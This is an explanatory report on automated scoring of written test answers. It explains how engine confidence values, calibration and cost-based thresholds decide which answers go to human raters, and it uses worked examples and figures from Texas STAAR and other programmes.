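# Using a model's confidence to decide which scores need a human rater

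## How written answers are scored and what a confidence value is

Automated scoring uses a computer program, called a scoring engine, to score answers that students write or speak in their own words. *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems* (Singla, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to Ellis Page, who argued in the 1960s that a computer could score essays. Many engines now attach to each score an estimate of how likely that score is to be right. A testing programme can use these estimates to accept some machine scores and send the remaining answers to people, who are slower and cost more.

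Human scoring starts from a rubric, a written statement of what an answer must contain to earn each number of points. For the reading questions on STAAR, the Texas state school tests, each short-answer rubric covers one question and runs from 0 to 2 points. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how educators pick anchor answers, which are real student answers that clearly show what a 0, a 1 and a 2 look like. Raters study the anchors, practise on further answers and then have to pass a qualifying set. In Massachusetts, a rater who fails the qualifying set twice cannot score the question, according to the state education department's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*.

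A reading is one rater scoring one answer once. Programmes check their raters with a second reading, an independent score from another person, and call in an expert to resolve disagreements. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a quarter of the short answers sent to human raters that spring got a second reading, and an expert settled every difference. Every essay sent to human raters got two readings. An essay's reported score on each dimension was the sum of the two raters' scores, unless they differed by more than one point, in which case the expert's score was doubled and used instead. Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency* objects to resolving disagreements when only some answers get a second reading, because the students who happen to be picked get a more robust process than the others.

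### Four ways to divide the work

Massachusetts uses only human raters for its shorter written answers, and Texas does the same for the Spanish version of STAAR. An automated engine can also do all the scoring. According to Singla and colleagues, the Duolingo English Test used no human raters in 2021.

An engine and a person can also both score every answer, so each answer still needs at least one human reading. On the ACT writing test, the engine replaces one of two raters. According to *CRASE5 for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026), the programme adds the two scores if they are within one point of each other, and a third reader decides if they are further apart. For the GRE, a graduate admissions test, researchers studied a design that uses the machine score only as a check (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014). In this design, the human score stands if the engine's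 score does not conflict with it. If it does, a second person reads the essay and the programme averages the two human scores, so the machine score is never part of the student's score.

In the remaining arrangement, the engine scores everything and people score a part. Confidence is one way to choose that part. In Massachusetts, people also read 10% of the essays the engine scores in grades 3 to 8. *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*, from New Zealand's qualifications authority (NZQA), describes substantial human marking, especially of scripts near the pass boundary. Texas, which was still scoring most answers by machine when Menchaca (2026) reported on it in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, combines several methods. People there score a random sample of about 10% of answers, plus answers that the engine flags as unusual or scores with low confidence.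 The random sample is used to check how well the engine scores ordinary answers, which can't be measured from the difficult ones alone.

Scoring systems sent doubtful cases to people long before large language models existed. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) describes two older essay engines that did this. E-rater withholds a score when warning flags mark a response as unscorable, and the Intelligent Essay Assessor sends essays to human raters when its confidence in its score is low.

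### From an answer to a confidence value

Suppose a question scored from 0 to 2 asks why a character, Marta, stays at the lighthouse, and requires evidence from the text. The rubric gives 2 points for a correct reason with evidence, 1 for a correct reason alone and 0 otherwise. A student writes, "She stays because she is worried about the boats. It was her job." The reason is correct, but it is debatable whether "it was her job" counts as evidence.

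Many engines are classifiers, programs that sort each input into one of a fixed set of categories. Here the categories are the score points. The classifier computes one raw number per score point from the text, say −0.5 for a 0, 1.4 for a 1 and 1.0 for a 2. A standard step called the softmax then raises *e* to each of these numbers, giving 0.61, 4.06 and 2.72, and divides each result by their sum, 7.38.

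| Score point | Raw number | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.37 |

The engine gives the answer a 1, the score point with the largest probability, and can report that probability, 0.55, as its confidence. Funayama, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) scored Japanese exam answers this way in *Preventing Critical Scoring Errors in Short Answer Scoring with Confidence Estimation*, and compared the largest probability with another confidence measure. The confidence value does not measure how good the answer is, so a blank page can get a 0 with a confidence of 0.99.

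Confidence also depends on the length of the scale. When Texas reports an essay dimension as the sum of two raters' scores, its engine runs two models and combines their probabilities. A total of 2, for instance, can come from 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or 2 and 0, so the engine multiplies the probabilities within each pair and adds the three products. If both models gave the probabilities in the table above, the most likely total would be 3, with a probability of only 0.41. This is lower because the probability is spread over five possible totals instead of three possible scores, not because either model is worse. A confidence of 0.41 on one scale is therefore not directly comparable with 0.55 on another.

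Not every engine works like this. The ACT engine predicts a decimal, such as 3.589, and cut points turn it into a whole score, so it has no probability for each score point. The Texas engine does produce these probabilities, but a second, small statistical model then uses the pattern of the engine's outputs to predict whether the engine's score will match the final human score. Large language models allow other methods, which this report covers later.

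A confidence value from any source can be used to divide work between the engine and human raters once someone sets a threshold. If the confidence reaches the threshold, the engine's score stands. Otherwise a human rater scores the answer, and that score replaces the engine's. This handover is usually called deferral, the term used in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026). With a threshold of 0.60, the answer about Marta is deferred; with 0.50, its score of 1 stands. Coverage is the share of answers whose machine score stands. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a study from outside education, a threshold of 0.53 gave a coverage of 62%, and 95% of the accepted answers were correct. The 95% is an average over all accepted answers, so it can be much higher than the threshold, which is the lowest confidence an accepted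 answer can have.

### Measuring agreement

Exact agreement is the percentage of answers to which two raters, human or machine, give the same score. Take ten invented answers, labelled A to J, that a human rater and two engines have scored:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Exact agreement with the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
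| Engine X | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | **1** | 8 of 10 = 80% |
| Engine Y | 0 | 0 | **2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | **0** | 8 of 10 = 80% |

Both engines score answers C and J incorrectly, but engine X is off by one point each time and engine Y by two. Engine Y gives full marks to a worthless answer and no marks to an excellent one, but exact agreement does not distinguish these errors from engine X's smaller ones.

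Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, does. It squares the gap between the two scores, so that a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss, and it compares the average squared gap with the one that chance would produce:

QWK = 1 − (observed average squared gap) ÷ (average squared gap expected by chance)

The chance figure comes from pairing each of the ten human scores with each of the engine's ten scores, which makes 100 pairs. For engine X, 52 pairs differ by one point and 12 by two points, so the average squared difference is (52 × 1 + 12 × 4) ÷ 100 = 1.0.

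| | Observed average squared gap | Expected by chance | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine X | (1 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Engine Y | (4 + 4) ÷ 10 = 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.33 |

A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Testing companies commonly want a QWK of at least 0.70 between engine and human scores before they use an engine on live tests. Neither exact agreement nor QWK means much without the scale, because changing the scale can move them in opposite directions. Wood and colleagues scored the same essays on a scale from 1 to 6 and on the summed scale from 2 to 12. For the first quality in the rubric, the engine's exact agreement with human scores was 71.1% on the short scale and 56.6% on the long one, while QWK rose from 0.85 to 0.91.

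### Ranking well and being honest about the odds

Agreement describes the scores, but confidence values need two measures of their own because they can fail in two different ways. For example, two engines could give identical scores to 1,000 answers, half of them easy and half hard. Both engines are right on 475 of the easy answers and 325 of the hard ones, or 800 in total. They differ only in the confidence they report.

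| | Share actually right | Confidence from "Ranker" | Confidence from "Flat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy answers | 95% | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 500 hard answers | 65% | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Ranker overstates its confidence on both easy and hard answers, and does so badly on the hard ones. Flat reports a confidence of 0.80 for every answer, and 80% of its scores are right, so its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't distinguish easy answers from hard ones.

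Discrimination is the ability to give right scores higher confidence than wrong ones, and Ranker has it. The usual measure is AUROC, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ranking would give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If a right score and a wrong score are drawn at random from Ranker's 1,000, the right one has the higher confidence 52% of the time and the two are tied 43% of the time. Counting a tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.73. With Flat, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

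Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of scores that are right. Flat is perfectly calibrated, unlike Ranker. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that calibration does not capture whether confidence ranks predictions correctly. Flat is the extreme case, because its confidence does not help separate right scores from wrong ones.

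Ranker is much better than Flat for dividing work between the engine and raters. With a threshold of 0.95, Ranker's 500 easy answers keep their machine scores, including 25 errors, and raters score the 500 hard ones. No threshold splits Flat's answers, and accepting 500 of them at random would give an expected 100 errors. Ranker's confidence values are also easy to correct. Scoring a few hundred answers by hand would show that 0.99 really means about 95% and 0.90 about 65%, and the values could then be relabelled. Relabelling keeps the order of the answers, so it doesn't reduce Ranker's discrimination, but it also can't improve Flat's.

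Until that repair is made, anyone who reads Ranker's confidence values as probabilities will be misled. A programme that set the threshold at 0.85, expecting at least 85% of even the most doubtful accepted scores to be right, would accept all 1,000 answers, including the 200 errors. Texas avoids reading its engine's confidence as a probability by reporting it as a percentile and sending the lowest tenth of answers to people. This method uses only the ranking, so it fixes roughly how many answers people read but not how many errors remain among the others.

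### What "right" means

A machine score counts as right when it matches a human's. The engine learns from human scores and researchers test it against them, so its scores can have no firmer basis than the human ones. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* acknowledges that testers rely to some extent on faith that rater training and agreement checks control bias and inconsistency in human scores.

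Human raters often disagree. On the two-point reading questions in Texas in spring 2024, two raters gave the same score to between 67.9% and 84.1% of answers, depending on the question. On the one-point questions, which ask students to rewrite sentences, they agreed on 89.7% to 97.2%. The ACT raters matched exactly on 68.0% of essays for that same first quality, with a QWK of 0.83. Funayama and colleagues report that the QWK between two raters ranged from 0.76 on one exam question to 0.96 on another.

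The ACT engine matched the first human rater 71.1% of the time, more often than the second human rater did. An engine that learned entirely from people can do this by choosing the score that raters give most often. Suppose the engine's probabilities for the answer about Marta exactly match the split among trained raters, so that 8% would give it a 0, 55% a 1 and 37% a 2. Two randomly chosen raters would then agree 45% of the time (0.08² + 0.55² + 0.37²), while an engine that always gives the answer a 1 would agree with a randomly chosen rater 55% of the time.

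On such an answer, 0.55 is the correct confidence, and no improvement to the engine could justify a higher one, because the doubt comes from the answer and the rubric. The Texas agency notes that its low-confidence answers are often on the border between two score points, so cases like this are probably common among the answers that a threshold sends to human raters. If only one person rated the answer from Marta's student, a second rater would disagree with that score more often than not.

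## When a human reading is worth buying

A human reading costs money, and the rater can get the score wrong too. Deferring an answer pays only if the reading removes more expected loss than it adds. For a single answer this depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the engine's score is right
- *L*, the loss from reporting a wrong score, in dollars
- *c*, the cost of one reading
- *h*, the probability that the human rater gets the score wrong

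If the engine's score stands, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If the answer goes to a rater, the programme pays *c* for certain and then loses *hL* on average. So it should defer when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c* + *hL*

Dividing both sides by *L* and rearranging gives

*p* < 1 − *h* − *c*/*L*

The right-hand side is the threshold. If a human reading costs $1, a wrong score costs $10 and raters are wrong 10% of the time, the threshold is 1 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.80. For an answer with a confidence of 0.75, the expected loss is $2.50 if the engine's score stands and $2 if a rater scores it, so the answer should go to a rater. At 0.85, the expected loss from the engine's score falls to $1.50, so that score should stand.

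| Loss from a wrong score | Threshold (*c* = $1, *h* = 0.10) |
|---|---|
| $2 | 0.40 |
| $10 | 0.80 |
| $100 | 0.89 |
| $1,000 | 0.899 |

As the loss from a wrong score grows, the threshold approaches 0.90, the rater's own accuracy, but never passes it. The price of a reading hardly matters when the loss is very large, so the decision depends on whether the engine or the rater is more likely to be right. If the engine has a 93% chance of being right about an answer, sending it to a rater who is right 90% of the time makes an error more likely, however much depends on the score. Higher stakes can still justify a better human process. If a second reading and an expert's resolution cut human error to 4% at a cost of $2.50 per answer, the threshold for a $100 loss rises to 0.935.

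If a wrong score costs little enough, a human reading is never worth buying. On a three-point scale, the largest of the three probabilities is always at least one third, and with these values of *c* and *h* the threshold drops below one third once a wrong score costs less than about $1.76.

Few programmes could put a dollar figure on a wrong score, but anyone who sets a threshold implies one. Rearranging the formula gives that figure as *L* = *c* / (1 − *h* − threshold). With $1 readings and 10% human error, a threshold of 0.85 implies that a wrong score costs $20. No loss, however large, would justify a threshold of 0.95 at that error rate, because it makes sense only if raters are right more than 95% of the time. For a given *h*, the threshold depends only on the ratio of *c* to *L*, so a $30 loss gives the same 0.80 as before if a reading costs $3.00, the illustrative figure per human-scored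 response in *From Efficiency to Sufficiency* (2026), a framework for costing automated essay scoring.

The derivation assumes that *p* is a true probability and that *h*, *c* and *L* are the same for every answer. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice, and the threshold moves when any of them fails.

### Chow's reject option

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out this kind of rule in 1957 for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on checks. The machine could either name a character or reject the input as too ambiguous. Each outcome had a penalty, and the best machine chose the option with the lowest expected penalty. Both of Chow's main papers on the rule appear in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), edited by Ashok Agrawala.

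The 1970 paper reduced the costs to three: *W*e for an error, *W*r for a rejection and *W*c for a correct reading. The machine should reject when its largest probability is below 1 − *t*, where

*t* = (*W*r − *W*c) / (*W*e − *W*c)

If a correct score has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of *L* and a rejection has a loss of *c* + *hL*, then *t* = *c*/*L* + *h*. This is the threshold derived above, with the human rater's average errors included in the loss for a rejection.

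Chow also showed that each additional rejection at the threshold removes *t* errors. With a threshold of 0.80, sending raters 100 more answers from just above it would remove 20 engine errors. The raters would make 10 errors, so $100 would buy 10 fewer errors at $10 each, which equals the assumed loss from a wrong score. At 0.89, the same $100 would remove 11 engine errors and add 10 human ones, so avoiding one error would cost $100. Raising the threshold above 0.80 would therefore mean paying more to avoid each additional error than the error costs.

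As more answers go to human raters, each additional one removes fewer errors. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), which applies Chow's result to a problem in statistical decision-making, notes that rejection, which here means sending an answer to a human, helps most at first and less as the error rate falls. Even the first rejections remove less than one error each on average. On a three-point scale, the model's score for the most doubtful answer possible still has a one-third chance of being right, so rejecting it removes at most two thirds of an error on average.

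According to the abstract of *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow's second paper, the error rate follows directly from the reject function, the share of cases rejected at each threshold. For a scoring engine, this amounts to adding up 1 − *p* over the accepted answers to get the expected number of errors without rescoring them. This estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities. For example, the invented engine "Ranker" from the previous section gave 500 easy answers a confidence of 0.99 each, which implies 5 errors, but it made 25.

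Deciding whether to buy a human reading requires probabilities that are well calibrated around the threshold, but they need not be exact everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a rejection cost of 0.2, which sets the threshold at 0.8. Any probability above 0.8 leads to the same decision, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. An engine that reports 0.99 when the true probability is 0.95 therefore still makes the right decision. Ranker reports 0.90 for its hard answers when the true probability is 0.65, so those answers are wrongly accepted without a human reading.

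### Selective classification and learning to defer

Chow's rule starts from costs. A programme can instead start from the quality it wants, as researchers on selective classification usually do. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, use the term for any classifier that may decline to answer. They describe such a classifier by its coverage, the share of cases it accepts, and its risk, the average loss on those cases. An engine that accepts 700 of 1,000 answers and gets 28 of them wrong has a coverage of 0.70 and a risk of 0.04. Lowering the risk generally means lowering the coverage, and El-Yaniv and Wiener study the best trade-off available. In one of their examples, a system is given a 2% error limit and produces the classifier with the largest possible coverage within it. Their theorems assume that some available classifier gets every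 case right, which can't hold for scores on which trained raters disagree, but the definitions still apply.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes three versions of the problem, which set a cost on rejection, a limit on risk, or a limit on coverage. *Soft Dice Confidence* (2024), a paper on image segmentation, reports that these are essentially equivalent mathematically, but that in practice people find risk and coverage easier to specify than rejection costs. Because of this equivalence, every risk limit corresponds to some cost ratio, and a programme may choose a limit that it would never have chosen if it had seen the ratio.

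Selective classification doesn't consider what happens to the cases it rejects. If a human scores them, the programme's final accuracy also depends on that person. Learning to defer accounts for the human's errors. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces the approach to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove that when only accuracy counts, the best rule is to defer whenever the engine's probability for its most likely score is no higher than the expert's chance of being right on that case. Their framework also allows a cost for consulting the expert, which can vary by case.

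The decision to buy a human reading should depend on the rater's likely accuracy on that particular answer, because human raters are probably less accurate on the answers that models find difficult. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) compared four models with human raters on essays in French. The raters gave the same score 78% of the time where all four models were right, and 63% of the time where all four were wrong. The same nine raters had scored more than 90% of the essays in both groups, so a difference between rater pools is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Raters can agree and still be wrong, but when two raters give different scores, at least one must be wrong.

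*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* found that raters spent more time on answers for which small language models reported lower confidence, with correlations of −0.43 for Claude Haiku, −0.27 for GPT Nano and −0.18 for Gemini Lite. If raters are paid by the hour, *c* is probably higher for the answers that a threshold selects.

Raters' extra errors on doubtful answers and the higher cost of reading those answers both lower the confidence threshold below which a human reading is worth buying. Suppose raters are wrong 10% of the time overall but 15% of the time on doubtful answers, and a doubtful answer costs $1.50 to read instead of $1. If a wrong score costs $10, the threshold is 1 − 0.15 − 1.50/10 = 0.70, compared with 0.80 from the overall averages. A programme that used the averages would buy readings of answers with confidence between 0.70 and 0.80, and those readings would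 cost more than they save.

The answer about Marta and the lighthouse is an extreme case. If a score counts as right when it matches a randomly chosen trained rater, the engine's score of 1 is right 55% of the time and a single human reading only 45%. A threshold of 0.60 sends this answer to a human rater, so the programme pays for a score that is less likely to be right. The human score would be more likely to be right if "right" meant the score an expert would settle on and ordinary raters matched the expert more often than the engine did.

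Mozannar and Sontag also change how the engine learns. They add a deferral output to the classifier, so an engine for a question scored from 0 to 2 would have four outputs instead of three. During training, every answer that the expert scored correctly pushes up both the deferral output and the output for the correct score. The engine can then concentrate on the cases where the expert is weak. In their constructed example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A simple classifier that learns from all the cases fails to separate the classes properly in either group, while one that leaves the larger group to the expert can fit the smaller group well.

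For this, a testing programme would need an ordinary rater's score for each training answer and a more trustworthy score to compare it with, which is unusual data to have. Programmes that use an expert to settle disagreements have both scores, but only for answers that got a second reading.

### Routing 1,000 answers

Suppose an engine scores 1,000 answers, and a confidence threshold splits them into 700 accepted answers and 300 deferred to human raters. On the accepted answers, the engine is right 96% of the time and human raters would be right 97%. On the deferred answers, the engine would be right 65% of the time and the raters are right 85%.

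| | Errors on the 700 | Errors on the 300 | Total errors | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine alone | 28 | 105 | 133 | 0 |
| Routing | 28 | 45 | 73 | 300 |
| Humans alone | 21 | 45 | 66 | 1,000 |

The first 300 human readings remove 60 errors, or one error per 5 readings. Having people read the other 700 answers would remove only 7 more errors, or one per 100 readings. Routing leaves those 7 errors in place and saves 700 readings.

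At $1 per reading, these ratios are also the cost in dollars of avoiding one error. If a wrong score costs less than $5, the programme should use the engine alone. If it costs more than $100, having humans read everything is cheapest. Between those amounts, routing is cheapest. For example, when a wrong score costs $10, the total cost is $1,330 for the engine alone, $1,030 for routing and $1,660 for humans alone.

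Human raters make 45 of the 73 errors that remain under routing, so improving the engine on the accepted answers could remove at most 28. Getting far below 73 errors would also require better human scoring of the 300 hard answers.

### Why the threshold should depend on the last answer accepted

The figure of 100 readings per error is an average over 700 answers that differ a great deal among themselves. Splitting them by confidence might give this:

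| Answers, from least to most confident | Engine errors | Human errors | Errors avoided by reading them | Readings per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (deferred) | 105 | 45 | 60 | 5 |
| 100 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 17 |
| 200 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 200 |
| 400 | 4 | 4 | 0 | none avoided |

The totals are the same as before, but almost all of the benefit of reading the accepted answers comes from the 100 least confident ones. If a wrong score costs $20, reading those 100 costs $100 and avoids $120 of loss, even though the average price of $100 per avoided error across all 700 suggests reading none of them. Raising the threshold so that humans read those 100 as well gives 400 readings and 67 errors, only one error more than reading everything.

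The engine is right on only 86% of the 100 least confident answers. A requirement of 96% accuracy among accepted scores would not reveal this, because the 400 very easy answers raise the accuracy of the original 700 enough to meet it.

A target for the average error rate can also waste readings. Under El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2% limit, the programme could accept about 533 of these answers. It would correctly send the 100 doubtful answers to raters, but also about 67 from the next group, where avoiding one error takes 200 readings.

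Oddly, an average target also makes one student's chance of a human reading depend on how easy other students' answers are. Suppose 400 more students submit very easy answers, and the engine gets 4 of them wrong. The programme now has 1,100 accepted answers with 32 errors, an accuracy of 97.1%. It could lower the threshold to accept about 46 more answers, on which the engine is right only 70% of the time, and still meet the 96% target. Those 46 answers would then go without a human reading, even though reading them would be as valuable as before.

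Researchers who apply confidence thresholds to short answers have mostly set them by average error. *Balancing Cost and Quality* (Funayama, Sato and colleagues, 2022) starts with the largest error that the test's administrators will accept, measured as the square root of the average squared gap between final and correct scores. It then uses a development set, made up of scored answers kept out of training, to find the threshold that accepts the most machine scores without exceeding that limit. The average covers all the final scores, including those from human raters, which the method assumes are correct.

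Under that assumption, the 1,000-answer example would have only the engine's 28 errors, when it really has 73. The assumption sets *h* to zero, so the threshold becomes 1 − *c*/*L* and rises towards 1 as *L* grows. Funayama and colleagues acknowledge that the human graders in their data do not agree perfectly, and they separately test the method on questions where graders agree less.

*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* describes another study that chose the threshold with Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a cutoff separates two groups. Here the index is the share of right scores accepted minus the share of wrong scores accepted. If the confidence values are calibrated, the index is largest when the threshold equals the engine's overall accuracy. Accepting one more answer with confidence *p* raises the first share by *p* divided by the number of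 right scores, and the second by (1 − *p*) divided by the number of wrong scores. These increases are equal when *p* is the overall accuracy.

The index would set a threshold of about 0.87 for an engine that is right 86.7% of the time, like the one in the example, and 0.95 for one that is right 95% of the time. A better engine would get a stricter threshold even if raters were right only 90% of the time and a wrong score did very little harm. The index includes neither the price of a reading nor the rater's accuracy, so it matches the cost-based threshold only by coincidence.

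### When some errors are larger than others

So far, all scoring errors have been treated as equally serious. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) states the more general form of Chow's rule, which is to reject a case when the expected loss of the best available action exceeds the loss from rejecting it. Using the largest probability to decide is right only if all errors count equally. Chow's 1957 paper already gave each kind of misreading its own loss, noting that mistaking a four for an asterisk may be less serious than mistaking it for a nine.

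Scores are ordered, so the size of an error usually matters. Consider two answers to a question scored from 0 to 2. In the first, the student writes "he" where it could mean either of two characters, and the answer deserves a 2 under one reading and a 0 under the other. The second answer clearly deserves at least a 1 but may not include enough evidence for a 2.

| | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Probability of 2 | Most likely score | Expected squared error |
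|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous answer | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 × 1 + 0.45 × 4 = 1.85 |
| Borderline answer | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.05 × 1 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.50 |

Both answers have a confidence of 0.50, so a threshold on the largest probability treats them identically. But a wrong score is usually off by two points on the ambiguous answer and always off by one on the borderline answer. Measured by squared error, which quadratic weighted kappa also uses, the ambiguous answer is almost four times as risky.

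The cost comparison from the beginning of the section also works here if we replace the single loss *L* with a loss per squared point of error. Suppose that loss is $2, a reading costs $1, and a human rater's expected squared error is 0.20. A reading then has a total expected cost of $1.40. Keeping the engine's score has an expected cost of $3.70 for the ambiguous answer and $1.00 for the borderline one, so only the ambiguous answer should go to a rater.

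Minimising squared error can lead an engine to report a score that is unlikely to be right. For the ambiguous answer, a score of 1 has the lowest expected squared error, at 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95, even though the engine gives it only a 5% chance of being right. The engine will therefore report 1 rather than 0, as a compromise between two opposite readings. At $2 per squared point, a score of 1 has an expected cost of $1.90, which is still more than a human reading, so the answer should be deferred anyway.

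Engines that predict a decimal, as the ACT engine does, can produce the same compromise without showing it. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, gives the ambiguous answer a 0.95, which looks like a clear 1. A programme that selects doubtful answers by how close the decimal is to a cut point between scores would miss this one. An engine that reports a probability for each score point shows the split.

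The loss can also depend on where on the scale the error falls. A one-point error matters more near a pass mark, where it can change the result, and the same formula accounts for this with a larger *L* for those answers.

### A fixed threshold or a fixed share

A programme can defer every answer below a fixed confidence threshold, so that the number deferred varies, or it can defer a fixed share, such as the least confident tenth, so that the threshold varies. For a single batch of answers the two methods are interchangeable, because every share corresponds to some threshold. When batches differ, the two methods can defer different answers.

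Suppose two questions each get 1,000 answers, and 100 answers to the easy question and 400 to the hard one have a confidence below 0.80. A fixed threshold of 0.80 sends those 500 answers to raters. A fixed share of 25% per question also sends 500, but takes 250 from each question. On the easy question, 150 of those readings go to answers above the threshold and cost more than they are worth. On the hard question, 150 answers below the threshold keep their machine scores. Taking the least confident 25% of all 2,000 answers would select the same 500 as the threshold, provided that confidence means the same thing for both questions. A programme that must fix the number of readings in advance therefore loses less if it pools its questions before taking the share.

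A fixed threshold is the right choice if the programme can buy any number of readings at the same price. Often it can't, because it has hired and trained a set number of raters for a set number of weeks. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that divides cases between a language model and a limited group of experts, where the cost of deferring a case depends on the current queue. A backlog raises *c* in the formula. If delays push the effective cost of a reading from $1 to $3, the threshold for a $10 loss falls from 0.80 to 0.60, and it goes back up when the backlog clears. The system doesn't know at the start how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, so it estimates this from human feedback on the cases it defers.

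Human accuracy can also change with workload. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models experts whose performance varies with how much work they have already done, and trains a deferral system that keeps their workload between a lower and an upper limit. If a tired rater's error rate rises from 10% to 20%, the threshold in the $10 example drops from 0.80 to 0.70. An answer with a confidence of 0.75 would then be worth a human reading early in the shift but not at the end. The same answer could get a human score or a machine score depending on the time of day, which reduces the total cost of errors but may be hard for a testing programme to defend.

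## What human ratings cost

The threshold formula uses a single number, *c*, for the cost of a reading. But programmes often pay for more than one reading of a deferred answer, and some of their costs remain whatever the threshold.

### The cost formula

Every deferred answer gets a first reading. Some get a second, and some of those go on to an expert because the two raters disagreed. The average number of readings per deferred answer is therefore

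*r* = 1 + second-reading rate + resolution rate

In Texas, a quarter of the short answers that reach raters get a second reading. In spring 2024, pairs of raters gave the same score to 84.8% of answers, averaged over the sixteen short-answer questions, according to the Texas Education Agency. An expert settled the other 15.2%, so the resolution rate was about 0.25 × 0.152 = 0.038 and *r* was about 1.29. If a reading costs $1, the threshold formula should therefore use $1.29 as the cost of a deferred answer. In the earlier example with a $10 loss, this lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.77.

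The whole bill has three more parts:

total cost = *c* × *r* × (deferred answers + check sample) + *c* × training readings + machine cost per answer × all answers

The check sample here consists of randomly chosen answers that the threshold would not have deferred, so no answer is counted twice. Training readings are the human scores the engine learns from.

Suppose 100,000 students answer a question. The threshold defers 20,000 answers, and the check sample takes a tenth of the rest, or 8,000. At 1.29 readings each, those 28,000 answers need 36,120 readings. Two raters also score each of 2,000 training answers, which adds 4,000 readings, and the engine costs one cent per answer. At $1 per reading, the total is $41,120, compared with $129,000 if people score everything. With only 5,000 students, the training readings still cost $4,000, so the total is $5,856 compared with $6,450, and the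 saving falls from 68% to 9%.

### Why programmes buy a second reading

Second readings let a programme monitor its raters, and a sample of answers is enough for that.

Second readings also correct scores, but how many they correct varies widely between questions. On one of the Texas sentence-rewriting questions, raters disagreed on only 2.8% of answers, so the state paid for about 36 second readings per disagreement. On the least consistent reading question, they disagreed on 32.1%, or about one disagreement for every three second readings. If the only aim were to correct scores, Texas would do better to move most of its second readings from questions with little disagreement to questions with more, but it still needs some on every question to monitor raters.

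The reported score for a Texas essay is the sum of two raters' scores. The state could drop the second reading and double a single rater's score, as it already does with an expert's score, but that rater's errors would also be doubled.

A second reading seems to cost less than the first. In *ASAP Pricing Study*, Topol, Olson and Roeber (2014) collected prices from scoring companies and estimated that a second reading of every answer, with an expert to settle disagreements, adds about 67% to the price of one reading. The second reading is probably cheaper because the programme has already recruited and trained its raters.

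Double scoring also changes what routing saves. The table takes 1,000 answers, of which a threshold defers 300, and leaves out expert resolution.

| Human scoring rule | Readings if people score everything | Readings with routing | Readings saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading per answer | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Second reading for 25% | 1,250 | 375 | 875 |
| Second reading for all | 2,000 | 600 | 1,400 |
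| Second reading for deferred answers only | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |

Under the first three rules, routing cuts readings by 70%, but each accepted machine score saves twice as much when the alternative is two readings. In the last row, a programme that used to read every answer once now reads the doubtful ones twice. It gets better scores on the hardest answers but saves 400 readings instead of 700. A programme that double-scores everything could instead let the engine replace one of the two raters, as the ACT does, but that takes 1,000 readings, compared with 600 under routing.

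### The Texas count

In spring 2024 the Texas engine scored 9,690,388 reading and writing answers, and people then scored 28% of them. The count below applies the state's second-reading rules to those numbers, before any expert resolution.

| | All answers | Answers that people scored | Readings per answer | Readings, hybrid | Readings, all human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 6,467,813 | 1,795,422 | 1.25 | 2,244,278 | 8,084,766 |
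| Essays | 3,222,575 | 942,102 | 2 | 1,884,204 | 6,445,150 |
| Total | 9,690,388 | 2,737,524 | | 4,128,482 | 14,529,916 |

All-human scoring would need 3.5 times as many readings. Essays make up a third of the answers but 44% of those readings, so accepting the model's score for an essay saves more readings than accepting its score for a short answer, and each essay reading also costs more.

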